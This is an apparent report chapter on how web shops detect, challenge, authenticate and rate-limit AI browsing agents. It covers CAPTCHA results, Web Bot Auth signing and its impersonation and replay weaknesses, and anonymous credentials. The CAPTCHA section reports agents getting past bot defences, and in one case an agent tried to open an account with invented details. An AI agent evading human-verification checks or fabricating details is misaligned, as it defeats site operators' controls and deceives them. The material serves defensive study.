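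The published experiments are too small to show that a detector achieves a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no mistakes on a number of independent human sessions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. The Davis researchers held back a fifth of their data for testing, including about 109 human sessions, so even with no errors the true rate could be nearly 3%. For the 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues, it could be around 10%. A shop would need about 3,000 error-free human sessions to support a rate of 0.1%, and they should come from many different people, because repeated visits by one person aren't independent.

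A false alarm may delay a person by only a few seconds if the shop just asks for an extra check. The harm can be much greater if the shop refuses the order or restricts the account, and a person wrongly stopped by a bank may miss a rent payment. A detector whose alarms are right 28% of the time might be good enough for choosing whom to check, but it would be a poor basis for refusing service, since almost three out of four of those refused would be people.

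False alarms will also probably affect some customers more than others. Someone who dictates text can fill a field without touching a key, and someone who uses a screen reader or only the keyboard can press a button without moving a mouse. Detectors associate both patterns with agents. A customer who uses such software could set off an alarm on every visit, even if the average rate for all customers was 1%. Neither the Davis study nor the one by Kang and colleagues reports testing people who use assistive software, so it isn't clear how often this would happen. A shop could find out by recruiting such customers to test a detector before switching it on.

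Detection reduces privacy even for people it classifies correctly, because the shop has to record everyone's behaviour to find the few agents. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton, Cranor and Christin, who followed 150,000 people for two years and found that a user loses 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session. A shop that collects such records to recognise agents may also be able to recognise individual people, including those who haven't logged in.

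### CAPTCHAs and other challenges

A shop that isn't sure about a visitor can set a challenge. A CAPTCHA is a test that should be easy for a person and hard for a program, such as picking out certain pictures. Newer versions often work in the background. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores the visitor without showing a puzzle, and Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser and may then ask for a click. Proof of work instead makes the visitor's computer complete a calculation before the page opens. This takes very little computing power for a shopper, but a company copying whole websites has to run millions of calculations, which is expensive.

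Fayolle and colleagues tested seven defences separately. The table shows how many tools in each class failed to submit a short form, which was the task. Several agents ran with more than one model or setting, and the results sometimes differed.

| Defence | Simple scrapers stopped (of 3) | Scripted browsers stopped (of 3) | AI agents stopped (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A `robots.txt` file asking bots to stay away | 1 | 0 | 0 |
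| Filter on the user-agent string | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 3 | 0 | 1, and 2 more in some settings |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA with a visible challenge | 3 | 3 | 3, and 1 more with one of its two models |
| Anubis, a proof of work | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Turnstile | 3 | 3 | 1, and 1 more in one setting |
| Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | 0 | 0 | 2, in some settings |

Challenges were thus very effective against older tools but much less so against agents, some of which got past every defence in the study. The researchers also tried two combinations of defences. One added the proof of work, the `robots.txt` file and the user-agent filter to Prosopo but stopped only the tools that Prosopo had stopped alone.

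The classifier could nevertheless tell the tools apart afterwards with 99.3% accuracy. Its task was easier than that of the defences, because it analysed completed visits after training on labelled examples of the same tools. A defence has to classify a visitor during the visit, often without earlier examples of the software.

A count of blocked agents can also include agents that refused to attempt the test. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in all 20 attempts, citing rules against getting around tests for humans, and the researchers counted those visits as blocked. The CAPTCHA worked in these cases because the agent respected it, so a shop that relies on such refusals depends on the agent provider's policy, which the provider can change.

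An agent does not always leave when a challenge stops it. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page in what looked like an endless loop, or tried to open an account with the CAPTCHA company using invented details. A challenge may therefore increase the shop's traffic, at least for a while, unless the shop also limits the number of attempts.

Challenges also burden human visitors. Fayolle and colleagues warn that several CAPTCHAs in a row may make a site much harder to use, and cite earlier work that raised privacy and accessibility concerns about the newer kinds. A shop could reduce the burden by challenging only the sessions that its detector flags. In the first row of the base-rate table, that would still mean interrupting 996 human visits to test 396 agents, and some of those agents would pass.

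Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free controls on their own site, with the settings that block AI bots turned on. Six of the seven agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the two companies' local agents ran in a browser on the laboratory's computers and kept working. The only agent Cloudflare stopped completely was Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's own directory of verified bots. The researchers think Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it had identified itself.

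## Agents that sign their requests

A shop can avoid this guesswork if the agent names itself and the shop can check the name. Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for that check. The agent provider's software signs each request with a secret key, and the shop confirms the signature with the matching public key. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had begun signing some of their agents' requests. The method works much better for cloud agents than for local ones, because a local agent has nowhere safe to keep the secret key.

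### Why names, addresses and shared secrets fail

Any client can copy another's user-agent string. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, fetched pages from the 10,000 most popular websites with two versions of the same client that differed only in this string. One identified itself as Chrome and the other as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page fetcher uses. About 21% of the sites served the first but refused the second. Between 18% and 28% of sites refused the client when it used other AI names, compared with 5.7% when it used the name of an unknown research bot and 0.5% when it used Firefox.

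The sites that refused a visitor using OpenAI's name couldn't tell that it came from someone else. An honest agent that announces itself therefore gets the same refusal as an impostor, while a program that calls itself Chrome gets in. Proof of identity made a large difference. The researchers also tested Claude's real page fetcher, which sites can verify because its requests come from addresses that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' own client when it used the same name.

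Address lists like Anthropic's are therefore better evidence than a name, but they also have problems. Meunier and Major (2026), in the current Web Bot Auth draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent provider often rents its servers. The hosting company publishes the addresses as its own, and little links them to the provider. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may carry a bad reputation from its last owner. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, adds that a bot loses its reputation when it moves to new addresses, and that blocking an address also blocks everyone else who uses it. The lists are useless for local agents, which use the customer's address.

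A shared secret, such as an API key, works well between partners. But the agent provider would have to arrange one with every shop its customers might visit, and replace any that leaked.

### The key pair and the directory

Web Bot Auth avoids these arrangements by using public-key signatures. The agent provider generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Software with the private key can sign a message. The public key lets anyone check the signature but not create a new one.

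The signature format comes from HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Web Bot Auth adds rules for automated clients. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the public history of a draft by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, records that the working group adopted the draft as its own document on 1 September 2026. The draft may still change before it becomes a standard.

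The provider publishes its public keys in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its website. For a fictional provider at `assistant.example`, that location would be `https://assistant.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, and the file might contain this:

```
{
  "keys": [{
    "kty": "OKP",
    "crv": "Ed25519",
    "kid": "[thumbprint of the key]",
    "x": "[the public key]",
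    "use": "sig",
    "nbf": 1796083200,
    "exp": 1798761600
  }]
}
```

The first two lines inside the entry give the type of key, here for Ed25519, a widely used signature method. The shop can compute the thumbprint itself, because it is a hash of the public key. The last two lines limit the key to December 2026. To change keys, the provider adds the new one before it removes the old one. The shop identifies the provider by the directory's address, so the provider keeps its identity when the key changes.

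### The grinder request, signed

Suppose that a cloud agent from `assistant.example` adds the coffee grinder to the customer's cart. Its software first assembles the signature base, which is the exact text that it will sign:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": shop.example
"@path": /cart/add
"content-digest": sha-256=:[hash of the body]:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
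   "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
   ;created=1796133600;expires=1796133660
   ;keyid="[thumbprint of the key]"
   ;nonce="[random value]";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The last entry is a single line, wrapped here to fit. Each of the other lines is a component, a part of the request that the signature protects. `@authority` is the shop's domain, and the draft requires the agent to sign either that or the full web address. The agent must also sign the `signature-agent` line, which gives the location of its keys. Signing the method, the path and the hash of the body is optional.

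The parameters at the end record when the agent signed the request and when the signature expires, one minute later in this case. `keyid` identifies which key in the directory the shop should use, and `tag` marks the signature as Web Bot Auth and not some other use of RFC 9421. The nonce is an optional random value that the agent uses only once.

The software signs this text with the private key and sends the following request:

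```
POST /cart/add
Host: shop.example
Cookie: session=[a value the shop set at login]
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (...) Chrome/...
Content-Digest: sha-256=:[hash of the body]:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" ...);created=...
Signature: sig1=:[the signature]:

item=grinder_12&quantity=1
```

`Signature-Input` repeats the list of components and all the parameters, so the shop knows what to check. The user-agent string doesn't have to change. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison examined a ChatGPT request that had a Chrome user-agent string and gave `https://chatgpt.com` only in the `Signature-Agent` header. Meunier and Major consider this useful because some sites need to know the browser to display a page properly.

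### The server's checks

The shop's server, or a content delivery network in front of it, then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the three signature headers. If it can't parse them, it may reject the request as malformed.
2. It confirms that the tag is `web-bot-auth`.
3. It looks for a stored key that matches both the directory's address and the `keyid`. If it has none, it can fetch the directory over an encrypted connection and store the result for next time.
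4. It rebuilds the signature base from the request that actually arrived, and checks the signature against it. If anyone changed the path on the way, the two texts differ and the check fails.
5. It checks that the signature hasn't expired and, if the shop enforces nonces, that it hasn't seen this one before.

In the third step, the server has to look up the key by both its directory address and its `keyid`. An attacker could publish a key at `attacker.example` and send the shop a normal signed request, so that the shop stores the key. The attacker could then sign a second request with that key but give `https://chatgpt.com` as the directory. A server that searched by `keyid` alone would find the key, accept the signature and record the request as ChatGPT's. OpenAI would have no way to notice, because the shop would never have contacted OpenAI's directory.

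Fetching the directory is also risky, because a stranger chose the address. An attacker could point the server at a machine inside the shop's network or at an endless file. Meunier and Major recommend refusing private addresses and limiting the size and duration of each fetch.

The result of a signature check can be verified, invalid or unverified. A request is unverified if, for example, the directory is down, and the draft advises shops to distinguish this from an invalid signature. Otherwise a provider's brief outage would make all its agents' requests look forged.

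Signature checks are easy to get wrong. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that wrote its own checker for ChatGPT's signatures, lists several mistakes, such as including the query string in the path or assuming that the components always come in the same order. Its engineers found mismatches by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's reference software and comparing the signature bases. A small shop would probably leave the checking to its content delivery network.

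### Copied signatures and stolen keys

A signature travels with the request, so anyone who sees the request can copy it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but a proxy or a log that stores full headers may still expose the signature. Signing the domain at least prevents a dishonest shop from reusing a signature to impersonate the agent at another shop.

The draft's minimum gives little protection beyond that. If the agent signs only the domain and its own directory address, the signature is valid for every request to that shop until it expires. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. Someone who copied the signature from a request for the home page could attach it to an order for four hundred grinders that evening, and the shop would record the order as coming from `assistant.example`.

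The example request is much harder to misuse. Its signature covers the method, the path and a hash of the body, so a thief can only repeat the same action, and only within a minute. Repeating it would still add a second grinder to the cart. To prevent this, the shop has to store every nonce until its signature expires and refuse any repeats. A shop that receives 500 signed requests a second would hold 30,000 nonces if signatures last one minute, and 43.2 million if they last a day. It must also check and store each nonce in one indivisible step across all its servers, or two copies that arrive together may both be accepted.

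The standard lets each side decide how strictly to guard against reused signatures. In the August 2026 version, Meunier and Major said that agents should include a nonce and never repeat it while the signature is valid. The September version drops that rule and refers readers to RFC 9421. The ChatGPT request that Willison saw had a nonce, and its signature covered the method and path and was valid for one hour. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare doesn't check nonces and recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. A one-minute limit without nonces is probably adequate for reading product pages, but a shop might want stricter checks for placing an order.

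A stolen private key is more serious than a copied signature because the thief can sign anything with it. The draft has no way to revoke a key. The provider can only remove the key from the directory and wait for every shop's stored copy to expire, which takes up to a day with the setting in the draft's example.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. For instance, a fraudster could register `chatgpt-shopping.example`, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. The signatures would show a shop only that repeat visits came from the same party.

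A signature doesn't prove that an AI agent sent the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password.

The signature also doesn't identify the customer. The same key may sign requests for a million people, and the draft leaves authenticating users and delegating authority to other standards. In the grinder request, the shop learns the account from the session cookie and the software from the signature. The signature fills the biggest gap in the website's log but doesn't change the row for permission. The shop still can't tell whether the customer asked for a grinder, set a limit of $80, or even knows that the agent is shopping.

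The signature in the worked example doesn't cover the cookie, so it doesn't prove that the agent meant to act in the account tied to the cookie. The draft lets an agent sign additional headers, which could include the cookie.

Two parties can sign the same request. In one of the draft's examples, a user's agent sends its request through another company's remote browser, and both sign it. The browser's signature covers the agent's, which shows that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it. Meunier and Major note that this doesn't show that the agent authorized the browser to act for it. A shop that wants proof of that authorization needs OAuth delegation tokens or one of the signed payment records now in development.

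A missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from a person or a program, because most web requests from both are unsigned. A shop can therefore use signatures to recognise agents that sign their requests, but not to find other agents.

### Agents on the customer's own computer

The provider of a cloud agent can keep the private key on its servers. If a provider instead shipped the same key in every copy of a browser or extension, anyone who installed the software could search its files or the computer's memory for the key. Hiding the key would only delay them, because the software has to recover it to sign. Once someone extracted the key, any program could sign as the agent, and the signature would be little better evidence of who sent a request than a user-agent string.

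The provider could instead create a different key for each installation. A thief would get only one customer's key, and the provider could withdraw it without affecting the others. But every shop would receive a lasting identifier for that customer's browser. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a specific person can be used to track that person, and suggest keys that stand for a company or a role.

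It can also be hard to determine which requests to sign when the customer and the agent share a browser. The customer might open the shop's website, ask the agent to find a grinder, change the quantity by hand and then let the agent check out. All the requests leave the same browser with the same cookie. To sign only the agent's requests, the browser would have to trace each one back to the click that caused it. This isn't always possible even in principle, since a page that the agent opened may keep fetching prices after the customer takes over. If the browser signed everything, it would label the customer's own shopping as automated, and a shop that blocked the agent would also block the customer.

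Remote signing solves part of the key problem by keeping the private key off the customer's computer. The local browser assembles the signature base and sends it to the provider's server, which holds the key and returns a signature. The provider can require the customer to be logged in, and can stop signing for an account that asks for ten thousand signatures in an hour. But the provider still can't tell from a login whether a request came from its own agent or from a script the customer wrote. Each signature also requires a round trip to the provider's server, and the delay adds up on pages that make dozens of requests. A browser could reduce the delay by requesting signatures only for important actions, such as placing an order, but the shop would then lose the signed record of what the agent read beforehand.

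In another design, the server would issue short-lived keys. Someone could still extract one from the browser, but it would soon stop working. The August draft mentioned a scheme in which a long-lived key signs short-lived ones, and the September draft leaves the subject to a separate proposal.

Device attestation is a way to check what software is making a request. Many phones and computers have a security chip that holds a private key and never releases it. The chip can sign a statement about the software running on the device, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the chip is genuine. An agent provider could require such a statement before signing requests from a copy of its browser. A script or an altered copy would then fail this check.

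The main objection is that attestation gives the makers of devices and operating systems a say in what software people can use on the web. Someone with an unusual operating system or a modified browser may be unable to produce an acceptable statement. Google met this objection in 2023 when its engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request an attestation of a visitor's browser and device. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, and Google dropped it later that year. A check that only the agent provider carried out would affect fewer people, because nobody would need it for ordinary browsing. It would still exclude open-source agents whose users had changed the code.

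A genuine agent passes attestation even if it has misunderstood the customer or obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and a genuine browser passes even if a separate program is moving the mouse.

### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed the public documentation for 30 prominent agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven agents published both a stable user-agent string and the IP addresses they used, while six explicitly presented themselves as Chrome from home or local addresses. For 21 agents, the survey found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

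More providers signed their agents' requests during 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says the company signs requests from its newer cloud browser as `https://chatgpt.com`. Google (2026) introduced its Google-Agent in March and in May published instructions for checking the agent's signatures. But Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of the agent's requests, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies build agents, signs requests by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Shopify announced support for signed requests in May 2026 and allows signed agents higher rate limits.

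OpenAI and Google document signing only for agents that run on their own infrastructure. OpenAI also makes a local browser, Atlas, and HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes its traffic as indistinguishable from standard Chrome's. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's page fetcher relied on a published address range. The *Index* lists Perplexity's Comet among the agents without signatures. It also notes that Browser Use advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

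OpenAI lists four companies that verify its signatures automatically: Akamai, Cloudflare and Vercel, which deliver or host websites, and HUMAN, which sells bot protection. Amazon's web firewall added the same check in November 2025, according to *web-bot-auth*. A shop that uses one of these companies can therefore accept signed agents by changing a setting, or in Vercel's case without doing anything. However, Lumar describes Web Bot Auth as still niche on the open web.

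So far, the agents that sign their requests are mostly those that cause shops the least difficulty. At launch, OpenAI's new cloud browser could not log in to websites or complete payments, so it could compare grinders but not buy one from the customer's account. OpenAI's older ChatGPT Agent signed its requests and could go as far as the checkout if the user approved. Signatures are rarest among local agents, which start out in the customer's logged-in browser.

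### Who decides which agents get in

A signature is useful only if the shop knows how to treat the agent provider it identifies. Few shops will research hundreds of providers, so most will probably rely on someone else's list. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced one such list, called "signed agents", which covers agents that act for individual users and not for a single company. According to a preview copy of Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, the company verifies a bot before the operator starts signing its requests.

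Nemethi (2025) raises the gatekeeper objection in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, praising the signatures but arguing that Cloudflare's version lets the company both judge agents and control their access, which also strengthens its business. A home developer can publish a key in an afternoon, but the key is no help at an online shop whose network doesn't recognize it.

Nottingham records similar worries among people working on the standard. Some fear that sites will come to demand authentication from every bot, which would favour large companies and make it harder to introduce new bots. Others object that finer control over bots shifts power from users to websites, and may stop people from using accessibility tools or agents of their choice. Measurements by Chen and colleagues give these concerns some support. A few intermediaries were responsible for the refusals they found, and 88% of the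 refusals of AI page fetchers did not appear in the site's `robots.txt` file, so an agent provider would often have no published rule to read or dispute.

Meunier and Major answer parts of this objection in the draft. An agent can publish its keys without a prior relationship with a site or approval from a third party. They also write that the draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently, and that each site decides for itself what to do with signed ones. Nottingham observes that signatures could even help small providers, because a company that rents its servers can move to new ones without losing its reputation.

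Cloudflare has also proposed a format for registries, which are lists of key directories that anyone can write and any site can import. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, the file is plain text with one web address per agent, and a site can use several registries at once. For example, a consumer organisation could publish a registry of agents it had tested, and a shop could use it alongside Cloudflare's.

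These replies show that the protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper, but one could still emerge. The content delivery network sets the defaults, and a shop owner who never changes them in effect accepts the network's list. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* presents signing as a way for publishers to decide whom to welcome, but that describes only publishers who make a choice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a two-tier web, with access for identified agents and restrictions on anonymous ones, as a possible improvement. Whether customers would see it as an improvement depends largely on how easily a new agent can gain access and whether it can appeal if a network leaves it out.

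### Privacy for agents and their users

Signatures reduce privacy by design. Meunier and Major assume that an agent wants sites to recognise it, and write that an agent that doesn't should use some other protocol. A signature reveals fairly little about a customer of a large provider, because the provider uses the same signature for all its customers and the site already knows who has logged in.

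Signing reveals more about people who run their own agents. The draft's example with two signatures uses an agent at `agent.alice.example`. If Alice is its only user, every site she sends it to sees the same name, including sites where she has no account. She can't discard that name, as she could a cookie, without giving up the agent's reputation. Small companies that sign separately have a similar problem, since a competitor could see from its own logs that a particular company's agents had been checking its prices.

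*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative in which an agent proves only that it belongs to an approved group, such as one whose operators have agreed to certain rules. The site can't tell from the credential which member is visiting or link one visit to the next, so it loses the ability to allow or block particular agents and to audit how each one behaves. It may still learn something from the agent's address or fingerprint.

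A shop might accept that bargain for visitors who only browse its catalogue. It would have more reason to require a name when an agent places an order, because someone has to answer for a mistaken purchase and the customer has usually given a name and address by then.

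## Setting limits on how fast an agent may act

A shop that lets an agent in still has to decide how fast the agent may act. An API can count each client's requests separately because each client presents a credential. If a GUI agent has no credential of its own, the shop has to count by something else, such as its network address or the customer's account, and may slow the wrong people.

### The token bucket

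Many services limit requests with an algorithm called the token bucket. Each client has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens, which are only a count, not access tokens. Each request uses one token, and the server adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request.

Suppose the shop gives an assistant a bucket of 100 tokens and adds 10 a second. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* lists the same numbers for one kind of request to EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. If the assistant sends 50 requests a second, it uses 40 more tokens each second than it gets back, so the bucket is empty after 100 ÷ (50 − 10) = 2.5 seconds. After that, the server accepts 10 requests a second and refuses the other 40.

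| Second | Requests | Accepted | Refused | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| 2nd | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| 3rd | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 4th and later | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

The refill rate sets the long-run pace, and the size of the bucket sets how large a burst the server accepts. Websites need to allow bursts because opening one page can trigger dozens of requests at once. A small bucket can also cause errors for an API client that stays within its per-minute limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, so a client that sends five together can get an error.

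### Error messages and quotas

An API normally refuses excess requests with status code 429, which means "too many requests". The reply from the grinder shop might look like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 30
X-RateLimit-Limit: 5000
X-RateLimit-Remaining: 0
X-RateLimit-Reset: [time when the allowance resets]
```

The second line gives the time the client should wait, 30 seconds. The other three give the client's allowance, how much is left and when it resets. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, sends these three headers with every response, according to its *Rate limits for the REST API*. A well-built client can therefore slow down before it gets an error. GitHub warns that it may ban an app that keeps sending requests while over its limit. AWS advises clients to wait longer after each failure and to vary the wait at random, so that they don't all retry at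 the same moment.

A website can send the same status code and headers, but a GUI agent that works from screenshots sees only the page. Unless the page shows when to try again, the agent may just reload it.

### Limits by client, endpoint and tier

An API can set different limits for different clients. GitHub allows 60 requests an hour from an IP address if the client hasn't identified itself, 5,000 for a person who has, and 15,000 for some apps owned by its large business customers.

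Limits also differ by endpoint, the function that the client calls. AWS gives most read requests a bucket of 100 tokens that refills at 20 a second, and most requests that change something a bucket of 50 that refills at 5 a second. GitHub counts most reads as one point and most changes as five, and allows 900 points a minute, enough for 900 reads or 180 changes.

Many companies also raise the limits for established or higher-paying customers. Anthropic, for example, allows 4,000 requests a minute to its Claude Fable 5.2 model in its Start tier and 13,000 in its Scale tier.

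A cap on requests wouldn't stop an assistant from ordering four hundred grinders, because that takes only one request. AWS deals with a similar problem by also counting the servers each request affects. A customer can start 1,000 servers at once, in one request or many, and then two more each second. A shop could limit grinders per account in the same way. It wouldn't need to know whether a person or an agent placed the order, so the limit would work equally well on the website and through the API.

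### Slack's limits on outside apps

By setting limits for a class of clients, a service can also decide which products its customers can use. Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, sharply cut its limits for some outside apps on 29 May 2025.

Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) describes lower limits on two API methods, one for reading a channel's messages and one for reading the replies in a thread. A commercial app that isn't in Slack's Marketplace can call each method once a minute and receive at most 15 messages per call. Apps that customers build for their own use can still make at least 50 calls a minute and receive up to 1,000 messages per call. At those rates, a customer's own app can read a channel of 30,000 messages in under a minute, while an unlisted commercial app needs more than 33 hours.

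Slack planned to extend the cut to existing installations in September 2025, then postponed this to March 2026. The current version of the notice exempts existing installations.

Slack gave security as the reason, saying that apps it hadn't vetted could use these methods to copy large amounts of sensitive conversation. Listing an app in the Marketplace is free, but Slack first reviews the app's security and checks whether it needs the permissions it requests.

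The complaint about competition came from AI companies whose products search a business's messages and documents. McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that the restrictions applied even when Slack's customers had given permission. Glean, one of the affected companies, told customers that the changes hampered "your ability to use your data with your chosen enterprise AI platform", according to Reuters' *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025). Dust, another affected company, stopped importing Slack data for new customers while it tried to get an app into the Marketplace.

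Security is a better reason for the rate limits than for the new contract terms that came with them. Apps that pass Slack's review for its Marketplace are exempt from the lower limits but not from the terms. Reuters reported that the terms stop Glean and others from keeping long-term copies of Slack data, which a search index requires. Slack says bulk copies can undermine its access controls. This is a real risk, since a copy may still show a private channel to someone who lost access after the copy was made. As an alternative, Slack offered a search API that doesn't require copying, but at first only to selected partners.

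Limits for a class of clients also depend on the service classifying clients correctly. On 26 September 2025, a faulty rule about app types caused Slack to refuse requests from customers' own apps for about three hours (Slack, *Trouble with custom apps*, 2025).

The lower limits cover apps that call the API. An agent that reads a channel through an employee's browser isn't calling the API as a registered app, so Slack would have to limit it the same way it limits the employee.

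### What a website can count

A website can count requests by network address, even for visitors who haven't logged in. But an office of 200 people may share one address, for example because they all use the company's VPN. If the website allows 60 pages a minute per address and all 200 are browsing at once, each of them can open about one page every three minutes.

Many internet providers, especially mobile ones, also put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address because the older kind of address has run out. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, found that sites in Cloudflare's traffic rate-limited these shared addresses three times as often as other addresses, although on average a smaller share of their requests appeared to come from bots (7% against 13.1%). They may be limited more often because they sent 16 times as many requests, a figure given in slides from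 the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025). Giotsas and Fayed found that such sharing is most common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, so people there are more likely to lose access because of a stranger's behaviour.

Counting by address can also be too lenient. An agent provider whose servers use 500 addresses gets 500 allowances.

The session cookie lets the shop count each person in an office separately, but one visitor can have many sessions. An agent that opens ten sessions gets 600 pages a minute instead of 60, and a visitor who hasn't logged in can get a new allowance by deleting the cookie. The shop could limit how many sessions an account may have open, but people log in on a phone, a laptop and a work computer, so the limit would have to allow several.

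A fingerprint is harder to discard than a cookie but may not be unique. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) notes that agents from the same platform run on the same software and hardware, so a limit per fingerprint could treat thousands of customers as one visitor. A local agent shares its fingerprint with the customer, so the limit would cover both.

The account is usually the best of these units once the customer has logged in. A limit on the account covers every address and session, and opening many accounts takes more effort than deleting cookies. The main weakness of an account limit is that the customer and the agent share one allowance.

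### When the customer and the agent share an allowance

Suppose the shop allows each account 60 pages a minute. The customer is reading reviews at 8 pages a minute while a local agent compares grinders at 70. The customer alone would stay well under the limit, but together they request 78 pages a minute, so the shop refuses 18 of them.

If the requests arrive at random, the shop refuses the agent and the customer at the same rate. The agent gets about 54 of its 70 pages and the customer about 6 of 8. The customer sees roughly one page in four fail and has no obvious way to know why.

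The result is worse if the agent retries without waiting. At 300 attempts a minute, it takes nearly all the new tokens, and the customer gets fewer than two pages a minute. If the shop instead resets a counter at the start of each minute, the agent could use up the allowance in about 12 seconds and lock the customer out for the other 48.

The shop could avoid this by giving the agent its own allowance of, say, 50 pages, separate from the customer's. The agent would then slow down while the customer's 8 pages loaded normally. But the shop would have to know which requests came from the agent. The agent provider is in a better position to help, because its software can identify its own requests and could slow down whenever the customer is using the site.

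An API lets a service set separate limits for a person and the apps acting for them, but the service has to choose to do so. GitHub counts the requests that apps make on a person's behalf together with those the person makes using their own access tokens. In its example, an app with a limit of 15,000 requests makes 10,000. It can make 5,000 more, but the person's own tokens, which have a limit of 5,000, stop working until the limit resets.

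AWS gives reads from the EC2 console, the web page where people manage their servers, their own allowance, so a program that floods the API with reads doesn't use up the console's allowance. A GUI agent working in the console would still share that allowance with everyone else who uses the account there.

### Limits without names

Signed requests let a shop reliably count requests by agent provider, but all of a provider's customers then share one allowance. The provider could add a customer number to each request, but shops could use that number to track people from site to site. Anonymous credentials are meant to give each customer a separate allowance without such a number.

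Privacy Pass, which dates from 2018, is the best-established version. Suppose an agent provider lets each customer's agent view 100 pages an hour at shops that accept its tokens:

1. **Issue.** The customer logs in to the agent provider, which confirms to an issuer that this customer may have 100 one-time tokens. For each token, the agent's software picks a long random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer. The issuer signs the disguised number. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves the original number with a valid signature.
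2. **Spend.** The agent sends one token with each request. The shop checks the signature and looks up the number in its list of used tokens.
3. **Refuse.** If the signature is wrong or the number is already on the list, the shop refuses the request. Otherwise it adds the number to the list and sends the page. After 100 pages, the agent has to wait for the next batch.

The disguise is called blinding. This example uses tiny numbers, where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret:

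```
Agent picks a token, 5, and a blinding factor, 2
Agent sends:       5 × 2^3 = 40, which is 7 (mod 33)
Issuer signs:      7^7 = 823,543, which is 28 (mod 33)
Agent unblinds:    28 ÷ 2 = 14
Shop checks:       14^3 = 2,744, which is 5 (mod 33)
```

The issuer saw 7 and 28, while the shop sees 5 and 14. Other tokens with other blinding factors would also have produced 7, so the issuer and the shop can't match the two pairs even if they compare records. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long.

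Cloudflare describes several drawbacks. Issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, which adds up for a busy agent. The shop also can't cancel tokens already issued, so an agent it catches misbehaving can still use the rest of its batch.

Two newer designs replace the batch with one reusable credential. With an Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), an agent can make a fixed number of requests to each site, including several at once, and the site can't link the requests to each other. But the site can't cancel the credential early. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies how to issue one, but the draft expired in September 2026 and the IETF lists it as dead.

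Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden balance. With each request, the agent proves mathematically that it has enough credit without revealing how much it has. The shop deducts credits and returns a new credential with the lower balance. It can deduct one credit for an ordinary page and twenty for suspicious behaviour, or cut the agent off by not returning a new credential. The agent has to wait for each new credential before it sends the next request, which would slow down pages that need many requests at once.

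All these designs need a way to stop one person from collecting many allowances. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that a rate limit works only if it depends on something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription. Apple's version, introduced in 2022, relies on device attestation. Mozilla opposes it, as it opposed Google's proposal in 2023.

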